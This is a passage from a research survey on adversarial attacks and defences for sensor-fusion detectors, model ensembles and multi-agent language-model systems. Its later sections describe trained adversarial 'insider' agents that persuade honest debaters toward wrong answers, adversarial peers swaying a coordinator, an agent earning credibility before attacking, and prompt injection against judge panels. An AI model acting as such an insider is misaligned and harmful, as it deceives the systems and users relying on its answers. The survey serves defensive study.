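To find out where a detector's camera input is vulnerable, they optimised two things at once: a perturbation *p* covering the whole image, and a mask *M* that sets how strongly the perturbation replaces the original image *x* at each point. The altered image is

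x′ = x · (1 − M) + p · M.

They minimised the sum of the objects' detection scores and a penalty on the mask's size, and left the lidar data unchanged. The penalty pushes the mask towards zero, except where altering the image hides objects. After thousands of iterations, the parts of the mask that remain high show the sensitive areas. They call the detector object-sensitive if the mask's average value on objects is more than three times its average on the background, and globally sensitive otherwise.

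They then tested two kinds of patch on 375 frames from nuScenes, a set of real driving recordings. One lay on the road and was meant to hide any nearby object. The other was attached to a single target object. The last row of the table shows a detector that uses no lidar.

| Detector | Sensitive area | mAP, no patch | mAP, patch on road | Fall in target's score, patch on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
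| BEVFusion-PKU | whole scene | 0.824 | 0.353 | 76% |
| BEVFusion-MIT | whole scene | 0.886 | 0.553 | 69% |
| TransFusion | objects | 0.758 | 0.759 | 89% |
| DeepInteraction | objects | 0.807 | 0.808 | 83% |
| UVTR | objects | 0.850 | 0.862 | 79% |
| PointAugmenting | objects | 0.724 | 0.716 | 76% |
| BEVFormer (camera only) | objects | 0.519 | 0.514 | 90% |

The mask correctly predicted which detectors a patch on the road would affect. For BEVFusion-PKU, the road patch cut the average precision for pedestrians from 0.990 to 0.242. A patch on the target worked against every detector but hardly affected detection of other objects. Although lidar gave the fusion detectors an accurate view of the target, the target's score fell by 79% on average, compared with 90% for the camera-only detector.

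The camera's contribution to accuracy was a poor guide to how much harm an attack on it could do. In the comparison above, the camera added only 0.03 to BEVFusion-PKU's mAP, but corrupting it cut the mAP by more than half. DeepInteraction gained even less from its camera, 0.007. A patch on the road had no effect on the model, but a patch on the target removed most of the target's score.

Cheng and colleagues also tested a printed patch on a closed road. They photographed volunteers from a tripod and substituted these images for the front camera view in 30 recorded frames, keeping the original lidar data. The pedestrians' average detection score fell from 0.672 to 0.217. The printed pattern still worked when photographed, but the test did not involve a moving car or lidar data from the photographed scene.

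### Three sources are not enough

When one of two sources is corrupted, the clean one cannot outvote it. In *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) tested systems with three sources and attacked one at a time. One system recognised actions in kitchen videos from images, motion and sound. Another detected objects on the road from a camera image and two depth maps, one from lidar and one from a pair of cameras. A third used video, audio and text to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The researchers attacked text by replacing one word per sentence, and the other sources with ten steps of PGD.

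Each attack was compared with leaving the source out. The standard road system had an average precision of 93.5% for cars. A system built without the lidar depth map had 93.2%, but corrupting that map reduced the standard system to 1.6%. A system can therefore do almost as well without a source and still fail almost completely when an attacker controls that source.

Late fusion did no better when Yang and colleagues trained a separate action-recognition model for each source and averaged the models' logits. Attacking any one source reduced accuracy from 27.6% to 0.0%, since one member can outweigh the rest in an average of logits. A majority vote would have limited each source to one vote, but their baselines did not include this method. Inputs built against a model that used only the attacked source also fooled the full system, so the attacker didn't need to know the fusion rule or the other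 inputs.

### Checking the sources against each other

Yang and colleagues' defence tries to detect when one of the three sources is inconsistent with the others. A small network compares the sources' features and outputs four probabilities: one for each source being the inconsistent one, and one for all three being clean. The fusion layer contains four more small networks. Three of them each ignore a different source, and the fourth uses all three. The system averages their outputs, weighted by the four probabilities. If the camera has probability 1 of being the inconsistent source, the result comes entirely from the network that ignores the camera.

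They trained the checker and the fusion layers on attacks against the complete defended system and left the feature extractors unchanged. On the road task, they trained only about 3.3% of the parameters. The table gives accuracy in per cent, or average precision for cars. The standard system merges the sources' features.

| Task and attacked source | Standard system, no attack | Source left out | Standard system, attacked | Defended system, attacked |
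|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions, images | 30.2 | 21.9 | 0.0 | 16.8 |
| Actions, motion | 30.2 | 23.8 | 0.0 | 22.1 |
| Actions, sound | 30.2 | 25.6 | 0.0 | 22.1 |
| Cars, camera | 93.5 | 90.4 | 14.3 | 85.1 |
| Cars, lidar depth | 93.5 | 93.2 | 1.6 | 87.8 |
| Cars, stereo depth | 93.5 | 92.8 | 3.6 | 89.8 |
| Reviews, audio | 79.8 | 78.6 | 56.9 | 73.2 |
| Reviews, video | 79.8 | 73.4 | 51.2 | 69.9 |
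| Reviews, text | 79.8 | 69.8 | 39.5 | 66.1 |

Text carries the most information about a review, and the standard system did worst when the attacker controlled the text, even though the attack changed only one word per sentence. The system's accuracy was 39.5%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

The defence lowered the score on cars by about three points when there was no attack, and recovered most of the loss under attack. It worked less well on kitchen actions because the checker made more mistakes there. The checker identified the corrupted source 73% to 89% of the time, compared with 94% to 98% on the road task, and wrongly suspected a source in a third of clean kitchen videos. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to redundancy, since a camera image and two depth maps describe the same scene, whereas the sound of a kitchen may reveal little about what someone's hands are doing.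 The checker can therefore use one source to detect corruption in another only if they measure some of the same things. It was also generally less accurate when it compared the separate models' outputs instead of their features, so the defence is harder for someone who sees only each member's answer.

The attacks used full knowledge of the defence, but they ran for only ten steps, which had been too few against ADP, so the figures for the defended model may be too high. The tests also covered only one corrupted source at a time. If an attacker corrupts two of the three so that they agree with each other, the clean source may look like the corrupted one. Cheng and colleagues point out that with only a camera and lidar, a mismatch shows that something is wrong but not which sensor to trust.

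### When one member can change the others' votes

When language models debate a question, the system often takes a majority vote of their final answers. *Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested debates among three honest agents and one corrupt agent, or insider. The system counted only the honest agents' final votes, so the insider could affect the result only by persuading them.

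The honest agents were copies of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. They debated 400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice exam questions, for three rounds each, and the experiment ran three times. The insider argued for a wrong option chosen in advance. The honest agents' accuracy fell from 68.9% to 25.4%, even though the insider was built on a smaller model than theirs.

Most of the accuracy loss came from training the insider. When the same small model was only instructed to mislead, accuracy was 61.0%. Ju and colleagues then trained it against a model that had learned from past debates how the honest agents respond, which lowered accuracy to 31.9%. Choosing the most promising of eight candidate messages in each round lowered it further, to 25.4%. The strongest earlier attack they tested left accuracy at 42.8%. A tester who had only prompted an agent to misbehave would have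 measured a loss of 8 points instead of 43. The trained insider also cut accuracy by 38 to 53 points on four sets of questions it had never seen, including a drop from 84.0% to 33.7% on medical exam questions.

An evaluator who applies the vote-gap formula to the final votes would count the persuaded agents as honest members who happened to be wrong. Recording each agent's answer before it reads any messages lets the evaluator see which agents were persuaded.

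Agents whose only task is to agree are also vulnerable. *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which agents start at random whole numbers from 0 to 20 and try to settle on one number within ten rounds, each sending a short message every round. Three honest GPT-4o agents succeeded in 95% of games when the fourth agent was neutral, 86% when it was told to prevent agreement, and 83% when it had also been trained to choose disruptive positions.

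The insider's effect depended on the temperaments Sun and colleagues gave the honest agents, which were stubborn, suggestible or neutral. With three suggestible agents, the prompted insider cut the success rate from 96% to 72%. With two stubborn agents and one neutral one, the success rate rose from 82% to 92%, although the rise could be chance because each setting had 50 games.

Ju and colleagues ran the same game with Qwen3.5-9B agents, which were worse at it even without an insider, reaching agreement in 45.8% of games. An insider trained only to choose positions cut this to 23.2%, and one also trained to write its messages cut it to 14.0%. All the honest agents have to agree in this game, which is a stricter requirement than a majority vote, so an insider can block success by unsettling just one of them.

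### Who can hear the compromised member

Ju and colleagues also tested six arrangements of which agents could read each other's messages. In each, five honest agents and one insider played the game for up to 20 rounds. In the comparison games, a neutral honest agent replaced the insider.

| Arrangement | Agents the insider reaches directly | Agreement without insider | Agreement with insider |
|---|---|---|---|
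| Everyone connected | 5 | 38.4% | 17.7% |
| Star, insider at the centre | 5 | 24.1% | 1.8% |
| Ring | 2 | 10.9% | 1.7% |
| Line, insider in the middle | 2 | 12.9% | 2.5% |
| Line, insider at one end | 1 | 2.6% | 4.2% |
| Star, insider at an outer point | 1 | 80.4% | 88.1% |

The insider did the most damage at the centre of the star, where every message between honest agents had to pass through it. At an outer point of the star it did none, because its only listener was a stubborn honest agent at the centre, whom the others could follow. On the ring and in the middle of the line, the insider prevented more than 80% of the agreement that would otherwise have occurred, compared with 54% when all agents were directly connected. Ju and colleagues describe the effect in those two arrangements as smaller because the success rate fell by only about ten points, but agreement there was already rare.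 A tester can learn almost nothing from placing the insider at one end of the line, since the honest agents nearly always failed to agree even without an insider.

These results come from four runs per arrangement and varied a good deal between runs. The insider had trained only on a fully connected group of four, so an insider trained for a particular network might do better. The agents all send their messages at the same time, so the experiment does not measure whether speaking last gives an advantage.

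Adding honest agents did not solve the problem. With four to eight honest agents, all connected, the insider cut the share of groups that agreed within 20 rounds from 44–56% to 19–23%. Extra time did not help much either. After 50 rounds, 62–66% of the attacked groups had still not agreed, compared with 35–48% of the groups without an insider.

### A coordinator that merges the answers

Some systems replace the final vote with a coordinator, an agent that reads the others' answers and writes the final one. An attacker who controls the coordinator decides the outcome, whatever the other agents answer. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested an honest coordinator with five peers, varying the number of adversarial peers from zero to five. Each peer gave an answer and a one-sentence reason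 without seeing the others' answers. The adversarial peers all argued for the same wrong option, and the coordinator received the five answers in random order.

The table gives the coordinator's accuracy on science questions from MMLU-Pro and on reading questions about gender from BBQ, a test of social bias. The peers used the same model as the coordinator. The text in the reading questions states the answer, so the coordinator could have worked it out without help.

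| Adversarial peers | GPT-4o, science questions | Qwen2.5 14B, reading questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 53.8% | 83.4% |
| 1 of 5 | 51.0% | 81.4% |
| 2 of 5 | 47.8% | 65.1% |
| 3 of 5 | 41.2% | 40.2% |
| 4 of 5 | 29.3% | 27.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 19.5% | 19.7% |

When three of the five peers backed the same wrong option, a majority vote would be wrong on essentially every question, but the coordinators still got about 40% right because they could use their own knowledge to overrule the majority. On reading questions where the correct answer is "unknown" because the text doesn't settle it, GPT-4o was still 82.7% accurate against three adversarial peers.

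But a coordinator can also give in to a minority. Qwen2.5 14B lost 18 points on the reading questions when only two of its five peers were adversarial. It did even worse at deciding whether a user's request called for an external tool. Its accuracy fell from 56.8% with no adversarial peers to 40.9% with two and 8.8% with three, although the question has only two possible answers.

The coordinator is also affected by how long and persuasive a peer's argument is, which makes no difference to a vote. When Ko and colleagues had one adversarial peer lengthen its argument from one sentence to three paragraphs, the accuracy of Qwen2.5 14B fell by about ten points on the reading questions that state their answer. More capable adversaries were also more persuasive. A Qwen2.5 7B coordinator scored 75.0% on the social-bias questions against three 7B adversaries and 69.7% against three 14B adversaries.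 In one example, the 7B coordinator sided with a single 14B adversary against four correct peers.

A coordinator that reasons at length before answering was also vulnerable. Ko and colleagues used OpenAI's o4-mini as the coordinator and GPT-4o for the adversaries. On questions about race that leave the answer open, the coordinator's accuracy fell from 98.6% with two adversaries to 66.8% with three and 27.8% with five. All the models in these experiments are small or well behind the current best, so the exact figures may not carry over to newer systems.

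### Votes, credibility weights and coordinators compared

Another approach is to give each agent a weight based on its record. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, start every agent at a default such as 0.5 and update its credibility after each question:

new credibility = old credibility × (1 + η · contribution · reward).

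The reward, between −1 and 1, measures the quality of the group's final answer. The contribution measures how much the agent influenced that answer, and η is a learning rate. In groups that discuss the question, another language model acts as judge and estimates the contributions from the transcript. An agent that often steers the group to bad answers loses weight.

They tested groups of five agents, three of them adversarial, in two set-ups. In the first, the agents answered separately. The system converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and returned the answer whose embedding was closest to the average. In the second, the agents exchanged messages over six randomly chosen links before a coordinator merged their answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for agents based on Llama 3.2 3B, with and without credibility weights.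 GSM8K consists of school maths problems, MATH consists of harder ones, and the last row covers the maths and statistics part of a multiple-choice exam.

| Task | Separate answers, equal weights | Separate answers, credibility weights | Discussion, plain coordinator | Discussion, coordinator with credibility scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 54.0 | 57.6 | 39.5 | 47.5 |
| MATH | 27.0 | 32.8 | 33.0 | 40.0 |
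| Exam questions | 35.0 | 37.0 | 20.5 | 35.5 |

Credibility weights helped in every row, and helped more after a discussion. With a plain coordinator, the groups that discussed did much worse on two of the three tasks than those that answered separately. The combining rules differed too, so discussion may not account for the whole gap. A smaller test on 50 programming problems isolates the effect of discussion better. A single agent solved 32% of them before communicating and 16% afterwards.

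Ebrahimi and colleagues also took a majority vote of the agents' answers after discussion. Although most of the agents were adversarial, the vote beat the credibility-aware coordinator on GSM8K and came second to it on the exam questions. They found that adversarial agents sometimes switched to the correct answer during the discussion, which may partly explain the result. Another possible reason is that a maths problem has many wrong answers, so adversaries who make different errors split their votes while the two honest agents agree. Ko and colleagues' adversaries all backed the same wrong option, which is harder for a vote to overcome and is what a careful attacker would do.

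The credibility scores depend on the quality of the judge. When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with Llama 3.2 3B as judge, the best group's accuracy on GSM8K fell by 54%. An attacker could also earn credibility before attacking. If η is 0.1 and an agent contributes 0.2 to each good answer, its credibility grows by 2% per question and doubles from 0.5 to 1 after about 35 questions. One harmful answer can lower that credibility by at most 10%, so the agent can behave well for weeks and then attack on the question that matters. The adversaries in these tests misbehaved from the start, so the tests did not cover this strategy.

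Defenders can also limit what the agents read. Ju and colleagues tested three filters in their debates, where accuracy with the insider and no defence was 25.4%. Hiding the reply whose answer had the least support raised accuracy to 46.1%. Hiding the reply that a separate model rated worse than the reader's own raised it to 36.8%, and hiding replies from less confident agents raised it to 32.3%. These filters remove replies that look unusual or unreliable, but a well-argued wrong answer may look like neither, and it gains support once it persuades another agent.

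Training the honest agents worked much better. Ju and colleagues collected the agents' replies during attacked debates and trained them to prefer replies that matched their answers without the insider. Accuracy was then 71.3% with no attack and 68.8% with the insider present. The training also raised accuracy under the strongest earlier attack from 42.8% to 68.1%. They did not retrain the insider against the hardened agents, so an attacker who did might recover some of the attack's effect.

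## Protecting a weak member or limiting its influence

Retraining the honest agents worked best in those debates, but a defender who has found a weak member can first try changes that take less work. The defender can change the combining rule to give the weak member less influence, or replace that member with a different model. If neither is enough, the defender can retrain the ensemble so that its members fail on different inputs.

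### Voting or averaging

Researchers disagree about which combining rule best limits a weak member's influence. Devvrit and colleagues favour voting. When they summed the logits of their TRADES, MART and PGD-trained networks, the PGD network's errors skewed the total, and robust accuracy was 51.9%, below the 54.86% of the MART network alone. A majority vote of the same three networks kept about 57.4% under the strongest attack they could devise.

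Yu and colleagues found that voting was the least robust rule for most of the ensembles they tested. The table shows their results for three DVERGE networks with added adversarial training, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03.

| Combining rule | PGD | AutoAttack | MORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged probabilities | 44.85% | 42.70% | 42.65% |
| Majority vote | 55.35% | 39.97% | 38.24% |
| Averaged logits | 44.69% | 42.70% | 42.63% |

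Voting beat averaging by more than ten points under PGD but trailed it by more than four under MORA, so a tester who ran only PGD would have chosen voting. Voting lost 17 points between the two attacks, while the averaging methods' scores barely changed.

The two groups' ensembles also had different members. Under AutoAttack, Devvrit and colleagues' PGD network alone kept 46.94% accuracy, at least seven points below each of the others. Yu and colleagues' members were more alike, so there was less need for a vote to limit a weak member's influence. A vote also discards information about confidence, because a member that is barely wrong counts as much as one that is confidently right.

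An experiment by Devvrit and colleagues supports this explanation. They took networks from five training methods, all with robust accuracies within 0.7 points of one another, and combined them in threes. The best of 20 ensembles with summed logits had a robust accuracy of 57.9%, and the best of ten with voting had 59.17%. Voting was still better, but by about 1.3 points instead of 5.5.

The different attacks may explain some of the remaining difference. Devvrit and colleagues attacked the vote through its least confident correct member, while Yu and colleagues attacked a softened version of the vote. MORA did not exist when Devvrit and colleagues ran their tests, and Yu and colleagues did not run the weakest-attacked method. MORA would have to lower Devvrit and colleagues' vote by another 5.5 points to reverse their result, which looks unlikely because it beat AutoAttack by less than two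 points on the vote in the table.

A direct test would apply every rule to both sets of members, run both attacks on each combination and count the worse outcome for each image. Replacing the PGD network with one as robust as its partners would show how much of voting's lead depends on a weak member. Until someone runs this test, voting is the better choice when one member is clearly weaker than the others, and averaging logits is better when the members are alike.

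### Rules that stop one member from dominating

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, designed the CrossMax rule to guard against the kind of failure that defeated summed logits, where an attacker raises one network's logit for a wrong class so high that it outweighs all the others. They took the idea from the Vickrey auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, so one extreme bid doesn't set the price. For separate networks of similar quality, CrossMax makes the same two subtractions as it does for inner layers, first within each member and then within each class, but returns the median score for each class instead of the third-highest.

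In this example, the attacker has pushed member 3 towards "dog".

| | Cat (true) | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Member 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Member 3 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Sum of logits | 9 | 17 | 1 |
| CrossMax score | 0 | −2 | −2 |

The sum picks "dog" and CrossMax picks "cat". Raising member 3's logit for "dog" to 1,000 would not change the CrossMax scores.

The second subtraction rewards a class for getting consistent scores, even if those scores are low. Suppose each of three members scores a different class highest, with the other two members' top classes one point lower and "fox" five points lower. Each top class then gets a CrossMax score of −1 and "fox" gets 0, so the rule returns a class that no member rated as likely.

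Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested the rule on ten separately trained networks, which they had not trained to resist attacks. At a budget of 4/255, the ensemble kept 22% accuracy with the full rule. Accuracy fell to 4% when they left out both subtractions or only the second, and to 0% when they left out only the first or reversed the order.

Their complete defence combines three networks that each apply CrossMax to their own inner layers. They reported that it reached about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 at 8/255, without adversarial training. The best published model on CIFAR-100 had 42.67%. The attack by Zhang and colleagues cut the accuracy of a single such network from 61.8% to 11.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 47.9% to 13.8% on CIFAR-100.

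Zhang and colleagues did not test the versions with added adversarial training, for which Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported 78% and 51%, because neither the models nor their training code was public. They also did not test CrossMax on separate networks. The 22% figure comes from two gradient attacks run directly on the rule, so it needs the same check, which involves attacking a copy of the ensemble that averages its members' outputs and then testing the resulting images on the real ensemble.

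When an attacker controls some members outright, a trimmed mean limits their effect, but only if the other members agree closely. *Robust Federated Inference* gives a sufficient condition for the trimmed mean to return the same class as the average of the uncorrupted outputs. By the paper's formula, with four of 17 members corrupt, a margin of at least 5.6σ in that average is enough, where σ is the standard deviation of the members' probabilities for the class they disagree on most. A margin can't exceed 1, so the guarantee disappears once σ passes 0.18. The trimmed mean can be close to the uncorrupted average and still return a different class. For example, if the uncorrupted average gives two classes 0.50 and 0.49, an estimate of 0.49 and 0.50 picks the wrong one.

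The same paper also trains a small network to combine the members' outputs. The network's output doesn't depend on the order of the members, so the defender doesn't have to train it on every ordering of the corrupt ones. With four of 17 members corrupt, the network's worst accuracy across five attacks on CIFAR-100 was 47.4%. Adding a trimmed mean raised this to 67.0%, and training the network on corrupted outputs instead raised it to 65.1%. Doing both helped only slightly more, raising it to 68.0%. On CIFAR-10, the network reached 51.4% with both steps and 46.0% with neither, but results there varied by two to seven points between runs.

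### Choosing members that work well together

A defender with a pool of trained models can look for the best combination instead of the best individual models. Testing every combination against a strong attack is slow. Seven models form 35 possible groups of three, so testing every group on 4,500 images takes 157,500 separate attacks.

Devvrit and colleagues use a shortcut that needs one attack per image:

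1. Divide the images equally among the models, and attack each model on its own share.
2. Run every altered image through all seven models.
3. Score each group of three by the number of altered images that at least two of its members classify correctly.

They compared the scores with the accuracy of all 35 groups under their strongest attack. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.53. This means the scores ranked a pair of groups correctly about three times in four. The best group was among the three highest-scoring groups in every run, so a defender could run the full attack on only those three.

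The moderate correlation is unsurprising because, for any group of three, four-sevenths of the images come from attacks on models outside the group. The score therefore mostly measures resistance to transferred images. An attacker who knows the members would attack them jointly.

The best group kept 59.84%, compared with 57.6% for the best single model, a network trained with TRADES-AWP, a variant of TRADES. The gain was larger without that network, when the best remaining group kept 59.2% and the best remaining model kept 54.86%.

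The winning group included the PGD network, the weakest of the seven. The runner-up replaced it with a network that was almost eight points more robust by itself, and kept 59.78%. Discarding the weakest model at the start would not have helped the defender.

Devvrit and colleagues measured how similar the networks' weaknesses were by attacking two networks on the same image and taking the cosine of the angle between the resulting changes to the image. A cosine of 1 means the changes point the same way. The average was 0.485 for two TRADES networks, 0.365 for a TRADES and a MART network, 0.24 for two PGD networks, and 0.2 for a TRADES and a PGD network. The low similarity between PGD networks may be why voting helped them most. Three PGD networks kept 54.15% accuracy under the best of five attacks, about five points more than one alone, while three TRADES or three MART networks gained about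 three points.

### Replacing a member after an attack

A defender can also keep spare models and swap one in when an attack succeeds. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*. A Rashomon set is a collection of models that all perform almost as well as the best one. Using six datasets on topics such as credit and criminal reoffending, they built Rashomon sets of small decision trees, usually with more than 100,000 trees each. They attacked the best tree and tested the others on the altered inputs.

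Replacing a fooled model helps only if the new model behaves differently on the attacked inputs. The error rates of two models on those inputs can differ by at most the share of inputs on which they disagree, so a near copy fails almost as often. In the experiments, the trees that disagreed most with the best tree on ordinary data tended to be the most accurate on the attacked data. The rank correlation between disagreement and accuracy was above 0.7 on four of the six datasets.

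An ℓ2 attack on one linear model lowers another's margin in proportion to the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors. A replacement at 60 degrees to the attacked model loses half as much margin as a copy would, and one at 90 degrees loses none.

The attacker can adapt to the new member, although Hsu and colleagues found that switching could still work when an attack targeted several trees at once. Showing outsiders many different models also reveals more about the training data. The researchers tried to reconstruct a set of 100 training samples from the published trees and made fewer errors when the trees were more varied. So a defender who rotates members should keep the spares private.

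### Training members to fail on different inputs

DVERGE is the clearest attempt to separate the members' weaknesses through training. Given training images of a car and a ship, the method slightly alters the car image until an inner layer of member A responds much as it does to the ship. The altered image still looks like a car, so the alteration exposes features that A relies on and people do not. The other members then learn to classify the altered image as a car. Each member trains in turn on images altered against each of the others, and the method picks a new inner layer at random for each pass through the data.

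Yang and colleagues designed DVERGE to stop images built against outside models from fooling the ensemble, and it did that better than earlier methods. It also cut transfer between members to 3–6%, whereas with GAL more than 80% of successful images transferred between two of the three members. MORA's results show that the reduced transfer did not protect the ensemble from white-box attacks.

Yang and colleagues also combined DVERGE with adversarial training. The combination classified more unaltered images correctly and resisted transferred images better than adversarial training alone, but it did worse against white-box attacks at larger budgets. They attribute the weaker white-box results to limited capacity, since a small network that learns varied fragile features has less room for robust ones.

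*Learning from Peers* describes collaborative ensemble adversarial training (CEAT), which gives more weight to images on which the members disagree. When CEAT trains member A, it adds a penalty if an attack on the image changes A's output. It multiplies this penalty by e^(μd), where d is the difference between the probabilities that B and C give the true class. With μ = 5, the multiplier is 1 if B and C give the same probability, and about 33 if one gives 0.9 and the other 0.2, in which case A's vote is likely to decide the result.

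Three small networks trained this way had 51.75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, compared with 44.27% for DVERGE, and both ensembles classified about 85.5% of unaltered images correctly. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under AutoAttack was 27.72%, compared with 18.88% for DVERGE. The researchers did not run MORA, but the lead is probably real, because accuracy under MORA and AutoAttack differed by less than 0.1 points on the adversarially trained ensembles in the table above when the members' probabilities were averaged, as they are here.

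Little of CEAT's gain over DVERGE comes from weighting by disagreement. Under 20 steps of PGD, DVERGE kept 48.72% accuracy and CEAT 59.25%. A version without the extra penalties, which trained every member on images built against the whole ensemble, kept 56.36%. The disagreement multiplier on the penalties added 0.7 to 0.8 points. A defender with limited time should first make sure that the training attack targets the joint decision.

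### Why independent failures would be so valuable

Hsu and colleagues prove how much a defender would gain if members really failed independently. Suppose an attack fools each of *k* members with probability at most *p*, where *p* is below one half and *k* is odd. If the failures are independent, the probability that most members fail together is at most

(2√(p(1 − p)))ᵏ.

The quantity in the outer brackets is below 1, so the bound shrinks exponentially as members are added. With *p* = 0.3, an exact calculation shows that a majority fails on 21.6% of inputs with three members and on 7.8% with eleven.

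If failures are correlated, the bound no longer falls to zero. Let ρ be the largest correlation between any two members' failures. As the ensemble grows, Hsu and colleagues' bound approaches

1 / (1 + (½ − p)² / (p(1 − p)ρ)).

For *p* = 0.3 and ρ = 0.1, this bound is about 34%, however many members the defender adds. The true failure rate may be lower, but it can stay well above zero. For example, if each member fails with probability 0.9 on the fifth of images that are hard for every member, and with probability 0.15 on the rest, the average is still 0.3, but a very large ensemble will be wrong on almost exactly the hard fifth.

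A white-box attacker can create this correlation. DVERGE members fail almost separately on images built against one of them, but an attacker who sees every member can search for one image that fools several at once. Low transfer between members is therefore evidence of robustness only against attackers who can't see the whole ensemble, and the exponential bound should not be used for those who can.

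The same caution applies to panels of language models that judge text. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* reports that these panels resist prompt injection (instructions to the judge hidden in the text) better than single models do, but an injection that works on every judge would remove that advantage.

### When more members help and when they hurt

Yu and colleagues tested DVERGE ensembles of three, five and eight members, with and without adversarial training. The table gives accuracy under the longer version of MORA. The two groups have different budgets, so results are comparable only along a row or within a group.

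| Training and budget | Combining rule | 3 members | 5 members | 8 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVERGE, 0.01 | Averaged probabilities | 25.26% | 39.50% | 55.57% |
| DVERGE, 0.01 | Majority vote | 22.91% | 34.46% | 46.10% |
| DVERGE, 0.01 | Averaged logits | 36.84% | 49.59% | 60.49% |
| DVERGE with adversarial training, 0.03 | Averaged probabilities | 42.65% | 40.75% | 39.35% |
| DVERGE with adversarial training, 0.03 | Majority vote | 38.24% | 36.01% | 34.03% |
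| DVERGE with adversarial training, 0.03 | Averaged logits | 42.63% | 40.87% | 39.43% |

Without adversarial training, adding members made the ensemble more robust under every rule, as Yang and colleagues had claimed. With adversarial training, each added member made the ensemble less robust, which Yu and colleagues call surprising. Accuracy on unaltered images rose as these members were added, from about 84% to 87%.

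The training objective may explain both changes. DVERGE gives each member one loss term for every other member, so each has two such terms in an ensemble of three and seven in an ensemble of eight. Unless the designer rescales them, they increasingly outweigh the single term for adversarial training, and the members learn more of the fragile features that help on ordinary images. Retraining the eight-member ensemble with the balance held fixed would test this. CEAT, which builds its training images against the whole ensemble, did slightly better with four members (53.16%) than with three (51.75%).

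A larger ensemble can also do worse for a different reason, when its rule requires many models to agree. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) compares three rules for combining detectors of spam text messages. A majority rule worked well with three models but got worse as the ensemble grew. In one set of detectors, its accuracy fell to 24.7% on messages with look-alike characters and 26.5% on messages altered by reordering. In another set, the figures were 20.15% and 19.90%. Requiring all the models to agree also worked badly, and a minority rule performed best.

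If a spam filter blocks any message that a small minority of its detectors flag, a spammer has to fool nearly all of them. Adding detectors under this rule makes evasion harder, but it also makes the least accurate ones more likely to get a genuine message blocked.
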